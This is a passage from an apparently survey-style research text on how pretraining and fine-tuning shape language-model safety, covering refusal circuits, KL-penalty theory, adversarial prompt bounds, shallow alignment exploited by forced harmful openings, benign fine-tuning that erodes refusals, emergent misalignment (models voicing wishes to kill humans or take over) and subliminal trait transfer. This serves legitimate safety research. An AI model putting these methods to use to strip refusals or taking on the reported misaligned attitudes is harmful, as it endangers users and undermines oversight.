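The MLP weights clearly account for more of the refusals than the attention weights do, but they are also more numerous, by about four to one in the Llama architecture used by the second pair. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how much of the model was copied.

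Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, each time choosing the block that produced the most additional refusals. They ran this search six times, once for each combination of model pair and prompt collection, and layers 8 to 11 came first every time. Each search had seven or eight blocks, so this is unlikely to be chance.

This doesn't show that refusal is stored in those four layers, because the blocks depend on one another. In five of the six searches, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals. Copying all the MLP weights from RealSafe also made the hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts. The unsafe model in that pair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is not a base model, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it to reason. The comparison therefore locates what one round of safety training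 added, but can't show what was there after pretraining.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that base models already refuse some harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of one set of these requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. One possible reason is that web text now includes many chatbot transcripts, including refusals.

A program searched each base model for a "refusal circuit", a small set of MLP neurons that produces refusals without the others. It left the weights unchanged and learned which neurons to switch on or off. It looked for a set that would make the model refuse harmful requests with all other neurons switched off, and whose removal would make the model comply. In all three models, it found a set containing less than 1% of the neurons.

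Each model refused every request in a new set of harmful queries when only this circuit was active, and none when the circuit was removed. On another benchmark, removing the circuit raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

The 100% refusal rate doesn't show that the circuit can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a circuit that refused everything would get the same score. The search also selected from a very large number of neurons to produce refusals, so it may have assembled a refusing network from parts that don't normally work together. Circuits found from different starting points overlapped by only 26%, which suggests that there is no single circuit to discover. The removal test is more convincing because it affects refusals that the base model itself produced.

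Safety fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a tendency that pretraining already created. This fits the wrapper account fairly well, but it fits less well with the common view that a base model will answer anything until it is trained to refuse.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against concluding that everything after pretraining is a matter of style. They accept that some refusals depend on a localised mechanism in the models that researchers have tested, but point out that this doesn't establish that reasoning circuits stay unchanged, or that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end. Researchers who find such a mechanism learn where somebody could turn refusals off, but not what else fine-tuning changed in the network.

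### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The wrapper experiments are based on the assumption that fine-tuning is a brief adjustment to a model that already has its skills. That was reasonable in 2023, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of maths answers or code. If this training creates new capabilities, the base model's abilities no longer indicate what the finished model can do.

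Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when the models had only a few attempts at each maths problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

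Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It will solve about 5 of them on the first attempt and about 99 within 100 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning might turn it into a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. The trained model is far more useful, but it solves fewer of the problems when both models get 100 attempts at each.

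One reason to expect little expansion is that the training needs correct reasoning to reinforce. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is none, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that these are the problems where the model most needs something new. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the current method mostly preserves the range of solutions that the base model could already reach. It also cites work in which models improved even when the rewards were noisy or spurious, which would be strange if the rewards were teaching them new skills.

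By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn from simple steps it already manages some of the time, then combine them into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. This is plausible because improvements at each step compound. If a solution takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. In practice, nobody could get the solution out of that model, even though it can do every step. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the solution 21% of the time.

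The paper also cites experiments on synthetic tasks, where researchers control exactly which skills a model starts with. Pass@k improved substantially after reinforcement learning in these experiments, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for maths.

Both sets of results may be right. *The Invisible Leash* mentions the argument that base models catch up only in fields where their pretraining was already thorough, and that reinforcement learning adds more elsewhere. The length of training could matter too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. The first mainly reinforces choices that already earn high rewards, and the model rarely samples choices that might be better. Researchers who stopped then would see the range of solutions narrow. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that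 a suitable curriculum can take a model past the limits of its base model.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still open in October 2026. It cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their own work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do it. In one study it cites, starting the response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the Qwen3 model, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. That part of the gain looks like a wrapper around abilities the base model already had.

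Much of the dispute is about whether a model that solves a problem once in several hundred attempts counts as able to solve it. For short maths problems with checkable answers, it reasonably does. For long tasks, the question hardly arises. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, a task with so many steps that repeated sampling from a base model would almost certainly never complete it. Even if every component skill came from pretraining, the ability to complete such tasks, which is what matters for safety, exists only after the later training.

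The ideal version of a model for testing capabilities has therefore had all the training that builds its skills but none that teaches it to refuse. The base model may lack skills that reinforcement learning adds, and the finished model's refusals may hide some of its capabilities. But the ideal version may not exist. Olmo 3 Think was trained on safety examples during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, so it had already learned to refuse by the time it had all its skills.

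## Theories of why aligned models stay close to their pretrained state

Jain and colleagues' letter-counting models kept an old skill after fine-tuning taught them a new behaviour, but experiments on small networks can't show that fine-tuning usually works this way. Four theories offer general reasons to expect it. They concern the penalty that developers place on moving away from the base model, the power of prompts to bring out rare behaviour, the order in which a model writes its tokens, and the size of the pretraining corpus. Each theory depends on at least one assumption that may not hold for real models.

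### The penalty for leaving the base model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if a model is trained only to maximise a score, the best possible version would output the highest-scoring answer every time. To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the model they started with.

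Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) for the same probability in the trained model, and r(x,y) for the score. Training tries to maximise

(average of r) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

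The best model under this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and the π₀ terms cancel, leaving

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof.

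An exponential is always greater than zero, so no finite score can reduce an answer's probability to zero if the starting model could give that answer. Answers with equal scores also keep their relative odds. If all harmful answers score the same, then on the rare occasions when the trained model gives one, it chooses among them with the same probabilities as the starting model.

Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. The score is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of refusals by e¹⁰, or about 22,026, and the probability of compliance becomes

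0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 22,026) ≈ 0.0000195

This is about 1 in 51,000. If the hospital tested its model on 100 such requests, the model would almost certainly refuse all of them. Over 100,000 requests, the hospital should expect about two harmful answers, with an 86% chance of at least one.

A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so it is not very surprising that compliance never reaches zero. The remaining compliance rate matters more, and it depends heavily on β. At β = 0.05 the model would comply about once in 1.1 billion requests, and at β = 0.5 more than 5% of the time. The rate also depends on the prompt. If some unusual wording makes the base model comply 99.9% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the trained model still complies 4.3% of the time. This assumes the wording was among the training prompts, because the formula doesn't apply to prompts outside training.

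The theory's weakest premise is that training reaches the optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculated the highest average score that any method could reach at a given distance from the starting model, and compared this limit with the results of PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning, and DPO, a form of preference training. All three fell well short on both a safety task and a summarisation task. Generating many answers and keeping the best one came close to the limit, but at large distances it took nearly 10,000 answers per prompt.

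The penalty may also be weak or absent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance, so short training might explain the closeness equally well. The hospital used supervised fine-tuning on example refusals without this penalty, so the formula doesn't describe its model. When developers do use a penalty, they often start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty keeps the model near that version rather than near its pretrained state.

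Lowering β to remove the last harmful answers is unsafe because some scores are wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from a wrong score grows exponentially as β shrinks. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers begin like a refusal and then give the harmful instructions, and the scoring model wrongly scores these 1.1 instead of 0. They make up 3.7% of the trained model's answers at β = 0.1, and 9.5% at β = 0.05, the setting that seemed to allow one harmful answer in a billion.

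### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what an adversary can do with a behaviour that training has made rare. They treat the model's text as a mixture of two components:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The model acts as though it had picked one component at the start and then written everything from it. A prompt changes the odds of which one that is. After a prompt s, the odds on the bad component are

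α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

An adversary can therefore raise the odds by writing text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊. If the logarithm of that likelihood ratio averages at least d per sentence for sentences drawn from P₋, each extra sentence multiplies the odds by about e^d or more.

To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and assume that the average score of P₋ stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. For any small tolerance t, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + t, and its length in sentences is

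(log(1/α) + log(1/t) + log 4) / d

This result is worrying because the number of sentences an adversary needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The experiments estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With d = 5 and t = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences if α is 1 in 66 million and 6.7 if α is 1 in 10 trillion. The adversary therefore needs between two and three more sentences when the bad component is about 160,000 times rarer. Generating 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds 1.4 sentences.

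The two components can't be extracted from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of P₋, the badly behaved component. They then used the copy to write prompts for the original chat model. The original switched to bad behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a protective instruction at the start delayed the switch by about one sentence. But the behaviours they tested were low agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which any model can express. A prompt can't draw out instructions for growing a pathogen from a model that lacks the knowledge.

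The theorem relies most heavily on the components staying separable. P₊ must keep predicting bad text worse than P₋ does, by a fixed margin, however long the prompt becomes, and this is harder to satisfy than dividing the distribution in two. Suppose the well-behaved component includes moderators' reports that quote pages of abuse before condemning it. After a few abusive sentences, P₊ might predict the next one about as well as P₋, and more abuse would no longer shift the odds between the two components. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to a margin that shrinks slowly, but not to one that disappears.

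The theorem also requires P₋ to keep producing bad answers after every possible prompt, not just to have some chance of producing one, so the 1 in 51,000 chance of compliance in the earlier example doesn't satisfy it by itself. The guarantee covers only the next sentence the model writes. It applies to the model alone, not to a product like Fable, where a separate classifier can block the answer.

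### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and compared how base models and their aligned versions predicted each token of those answers. In both the Llama and Gemma models they tested, the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

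Changing the opening of a base model's answer is enough to produce a refusal because the model can already continue a refusal once it has started. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same change reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The opening works much like the wrapper in the letter-counting experiments.

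In one experiment, aligned models had to begin their responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

A model at the optimum of the penalty formula should do better than this. With the numbers from the earlier example, the formula multiplies the odds of turning back to a refusal after a harmful opening by e¹⁰, provided that the score gives full credit for turning back. If the base model turned back 1% of the time, the optimal model would do so 99.6% of the time. The optimal model would carry on half the time only if the base model turned back about once in 22,000 attempts.

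Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training does little to change what a model writes after a harmful opening. During reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces such an opening, so training has few chances to correct what follows. Supervised examples don't help either, because people don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then refuse.

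Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive shallow alignment from the base model's autoregressive consistency, which is its tendency to continue an answer in the way it began. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.2, the gradient has size 0.8. For a later token in the refusal with probability 0.99, the size is 0.01, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the opening.

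One theorem assumes that, beyond some position in the training answers, the base model gives each token a probability close to 1. If the gradients and step size also meet certain conditions, the trained model's predictions at those later positions stay close to the base model's. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The assumption of near-certainty is the weakest premise. Lyu and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. At that value, the theorem's main bound on the gradient is uninformative because every probability distribution satisfies it. They acknowledge that the data support only a "soft" version of the assumption.

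The theorem also requires smaller training steps as their number grows, which keeps the total movement of the weights below a fixed limit. It therefore applies only to light training and can't show that heavy training would stay shallow.

An earlier explanation also relies on gradients. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal because all later predictions depend on them, while the signal from a late token weakens as it passes through a longer context. The paper reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. The argument is informal, and the measurement would look the same if the cause were how predictable the tokens are rather than their position.

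Training on a late token to which the base model assigns low probability can help separate these explanations. It should have little effect if position is what matters, but a large effect if predictability is. Qi and colleagues trained on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, so that the unlikely token comes late. Deeper into the answer, the model's predictions did move away from the base model's, which favours the predictability explanation.

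A model may still represent harm internally even if safety training has changed its outputs only shallowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens a chatbot's reply, inserted it partway through an answer, and examined the network's internal values there. Those values separated harmful text from harmless text more clearly the further into the answer the marker was placed. In the models tested, the information needed to stop was available even where training had not taught the model to use it.

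### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares an aligned model to a stretched spring. It calls the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour elasticity, and explains this tendency by treating a language model as a program for compressing files. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits the dataset needs. If one model of limited size must compress several datasets, it saves the most space by favouring the largest.

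Theorem 3.2 in Ji and colleagues' paper involves three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment, and a much smaller one for later fine-tuning. If the pretraining dataset is k times the size of the alignment dataset, then under the theorem, as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Olmo 3 was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in all training after the base model, so the difference in its case would be on the order of a hundredfold. Ji and colleagues conclude that a little further training can undo alignment while barely affecting what the model learned in pretraining.

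The paper defines the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so a higher value means better compression, but the text takes it to mean worse compression. The theorem has this rate rising for both datasets. By the paper's definition, then, adding the third dataset makes both of the others slightly easier to compress. The ratio between the two changes is still k, but a ratio between two improvements isn't evidence that a model forgets its alignment.

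The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and that the distribution has the same parameters for all three datasets. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

More fundamentally, the theorem covers a model trained on all three datasets pooled together, not one trained on them in sequence, as developers do. The order of pooled data has no effect, and there is no earlier state for the model to return to. In practice, the model normally sees no pretraining text during fine-tuning, so its objective doesn't reward continuing to compress that text well. Pretraining can then affect the result only through the starting weights. A proof for sequential training would have to show that fine-tuning changes the model less when a larger corpus produced those weights.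 The paper has no such proof, so the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

The first experiments tested resistance, the idea that moving a model back towards its pretrained state is easier than moving it away. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saved a version after each third of the data, and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained the later versions on the earlier versions' answers, and the other way round. A lower training error would mean the change was easier.

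Moving a model back to an earlier version gave a lower error than moving it forward to a later one in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the error was 0.167 going from the last version to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. The differences on the safety data were often tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama2-13B. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance, but the earlier versions may have written more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to learn. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would test this. The first version had also been through a third of the fine-tuning, so it was not the pretrained model.

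The second set of experiments tested rebound, the idea that a model trained harder in one direction reverts faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models with more safe or positive training had scores that started higher, dropped faster when the opposite training began, and ended up lower. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens).

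Gradient size could explain the fast initial drop without any pull back towards the pretrained state. A model with more training on safe answers gives unsafe ones a lower probability, so each unsafe example produces a larger gradient. This makes it harder to explain why those models ended up worse than models with less training on safe answers. But unsafe answers differ from pretraining text, so a model that moves towards unsafe answers isn't necessarily returning to its pretrained state. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern on the film reviews when they reversed the order and trained on negative examples before positive ones. That would be odd if the models were returning to one fixed pretrained state, unless that state lies somewhere between positive and negative.

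*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how far aligned models were from their pretrained versions after fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples with either the largest gradients or moderate ones. Models trained on the large-gradient examples stayed closer to the pretrained model. Their KL divergence from it was 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.14 for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.68 and 0.18 after training on the moderate-gradient examples.

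This fits elasticity better than the rebound tests do, because the data contained nothing unsafe. However, the comparison doesn't give the aligned models' distance from the pretrained model before this training, so it can't show whether either group moved back towards the pretrained model or both moved away by different amounts. The large gradients also pointed only weakly towards the pretrained weights, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and no effect in the middle layers. The paper calls this preliminary support.

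### A larger or earlier dose of safety training

Suppose the hospital wrote 20,000 refusals instead of 2,000, or its supplier had put safety examples into pretraining. The theories predict different results.

Under the penalty formula, more training of the same kind can bring a model to its optimum but not past it. In the worked example, the model still complies with 1 in 51,000 requests unless the developer changes β or the scores. Training done earlier is more useful because it changes the starting model. If the base model complied 3% of the time instead of 30%, the trained model would comply with about 1 in 712,000 requests.

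The theorem about prompts is less encouraging for either approach. At d = 5, making the bad component ten times rarer adds less than half a sentence to the prompt needed to elicit it. More training could even shorten that prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was five times as large in the Llama 2 chat model as in its pretrained version, and they conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Including safety data in pretraining would avoid the theorem's limit only if it left no separable bad component.

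If alignment is shallow because later tokens are predictable, the type of example should matter more than the number. Another 18,000 ordinary refusals would mostly repeat an opening the model has already learned. The organisation of training can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with staged safety training, which raised average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers from 3.3 to 9.0. Early training should help if it teaches the base model to turn back from harmful openings, since the theorem of Lyu and colleagues would no longer apply to that model.

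The elasticity theorem and the rebound experiments conflict on whether more alignment data makes alignment last longer. More alignment data makes k smaller, so by the usual reading of the theorem, alignment should wear off more slowly relative to pretraining. In the rebound experiments, however, models given more safe training later lost their safety faster. The theorem doesn't distinguish between data seen early and late, because it pools all the data. The spring comparison suggests that timing matters, since safety examples in pretraining would help form the state to which the model returns. One test would be to give two matched models the same safety data, one during pretraining and the other afterwards, and then fine-tune both on something else.

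## Whether a harmless fine-tuning dataset yields a safe model

A model that was safe before the hospital trained it on the booking transcripts may not be safe afterward, even if someone read every transcript first and found nothing harmful. Reading the transcripts checks only what each example contains, but training changes weights that the model also uses for everything else.

Training on one kind of text can bring back forgotten text of another kind when their gradients point in similar directions. But if the gradient on the booking transcripts points against the gradient on a refusal the model should give, training on the transcripts makes that refusal less likely. Nobody can tell whether this will happen by reading the transcripts. Because the training data contains no refusals, later training steps don't restore the refusal.

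### Ordinary instructions and lost refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Safety fell in all five combinations of model and dataset they tested.

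Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 safety examples added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000. That model is now obsolete, but *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports similar damage to safety in models that process sound.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how repeatable such scores are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on a similar dataset called Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests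 under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. A hospital that trained its model only once wouldn't know whether another seed would have given a noticeably different result.

Even a single model can answer inconsistently. One fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user for asking it to insult Asian students, then wrote the insults when asked again.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose far less. They conclude that new content raises compliance more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do.

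The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the names and download links it gives are those of the base versions, which Meta and Mistral release separately. If the experiments did start from base models, there was little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may have come from the models learning to answer requests of any kind. Either way, the variation between seeds is a problem for testers.

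GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service than before. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training, but outsiders can't tell whether these change the weights or filter the answers.

### Similarity between safety data and task data

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safety more than others. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the difference comes from how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the data used to train the model to be safe. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own aligned models from Llama 2 base models, using general chat examples and a pool of about 7,700 safety examples.

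They represented each example by the network's internal values at its last token and compared these with the values for the task data. For one set of models they used the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, and for another the 5,000 least similar. Then they fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or SAMSum, a collection of chat dialogues with summaries. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests.

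| Model and safety data | Before task training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, most similar | 16.7 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, least similar | 10.3 | 48.7 | 70.0 |

The models with the least similar safety data did better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. But the 13B models already differed by about 6 points on average before the task training, which may account for much of their later gap. Nearly all the scores are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests about 300 test prompts. With so few prompts, a 5-point gap could be chance.

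Similarity may therefore matter, but harmless training raised the share of unsafe responses by 29 to 64 points regardless of which safety data the model was trained on. The hospital would still have needed to test the model again, even with better safety data. SAMSum is also a fair stand-in for booking transcripts, since it consists of ordinary messages between people.

### Emergent misalignment

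A hospital can rerun its refusal test to check for lost refusals, but that test could miss a change that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models began to behave badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, recount that GPT-4o expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world, though the training data contained nothing of the kind.

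Insecure code isn't harmless, and a careful reviewer would reject it, but a filter looking for violence or hate would let it through. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the context of the examples also matters. A reviewer who looked only at the answers would miss that context.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it was much less common in the 12 open models they tested. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about being betrayed by someone. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, were significantly worse after insecure code under both random seeds. Three others were worse under one seed.

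The training data seems to matter as well as the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using prompts outside the subject of their training data, and counted 27%, 35% and 27% of their answers as misaligned, respectively. For a hospital, bad medical advice is a more realistic risk than insecure code, because old notes may contain bad advice.

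Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early, since the models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, they found an earlier version with at least 90% of the task skill and no significant misalignment. This is a useful precaution, but a test with 720 answers per model can miss a small effect. The early version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

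Emergent misalignment can occur without a loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found that it gave harmful answers to innocent questions, while its responses to harmful questions were largely unchanged. The hospital's refusal rate could therefore stay at 98% while the model gave patients dangerous advice.

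Rao and colleagues also found that claims of an easy fix for misalignment can be misleading. Forty examples of good advice seemed to correct their model, and further bad advice did not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice did make the model misaligned again.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. What the model learned earlier may be part of the reason. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards, using activations from either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned models. The fine-tuning data alone would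 not have contained that information.

### Traits hidden in filtered data

A good enough reviewer could find the problem in a dataset of insecure code, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a dataset that seems to contain nothing to find. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning and found that it largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

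A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start with weights w, and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount d. On some input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η JᵀJd. The inner product of this movement with the teacher's is

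η × ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher therefore never moves the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's own change. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer works. The calculation covers one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much a teacher and student model must share for subliminal learning to occur. They used small base models, mostly from the Pythia family, and counted a student as affected if it preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

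| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in the animal's probability among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The "starting weights" here are those before pretraining. Sharing them greatly helps a trait pass from one model to another, but a trait can pass without shared weights. Results on this point are mixed for larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model was trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of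 its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named them in 57% to 80% of its answers.

Better filtering may not help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, so no single sequence contained anything a reviewer could object to. The Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, though the OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

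The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 13% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA because they got transfer in a Pythia model while training all its weights.

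Most of these experiments involve favourite animals, which are not a safety problem, but Schreiber and Goldstein credit Cloud and colleagues with showing that misalignment can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can too. In that study, a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data.

In reinforcement learning, the student may receive no text from the teacher. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, passed a trait to a student through the scores a judge model gave the student's answers. A hospital that used another copy of its base model to write training examples or judge its model's answers would have to know how someone had trained that copy, because reading the data wouldn't be enough to show that its model was safe.

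### Limits imposed during fine-tuning

A developer can limit how much training changes the model's answers to a set of safety prompts, instead of relying on a check of the data. Many methods do this by controlling the average loss of safety. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) object in *Beyond Average Safety* that an average can hide a few severe failures.

For each safety prompt, they take a stored safe reply and define its degradation as

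Δ = log(probability before fine-tuning) − log(probability after)

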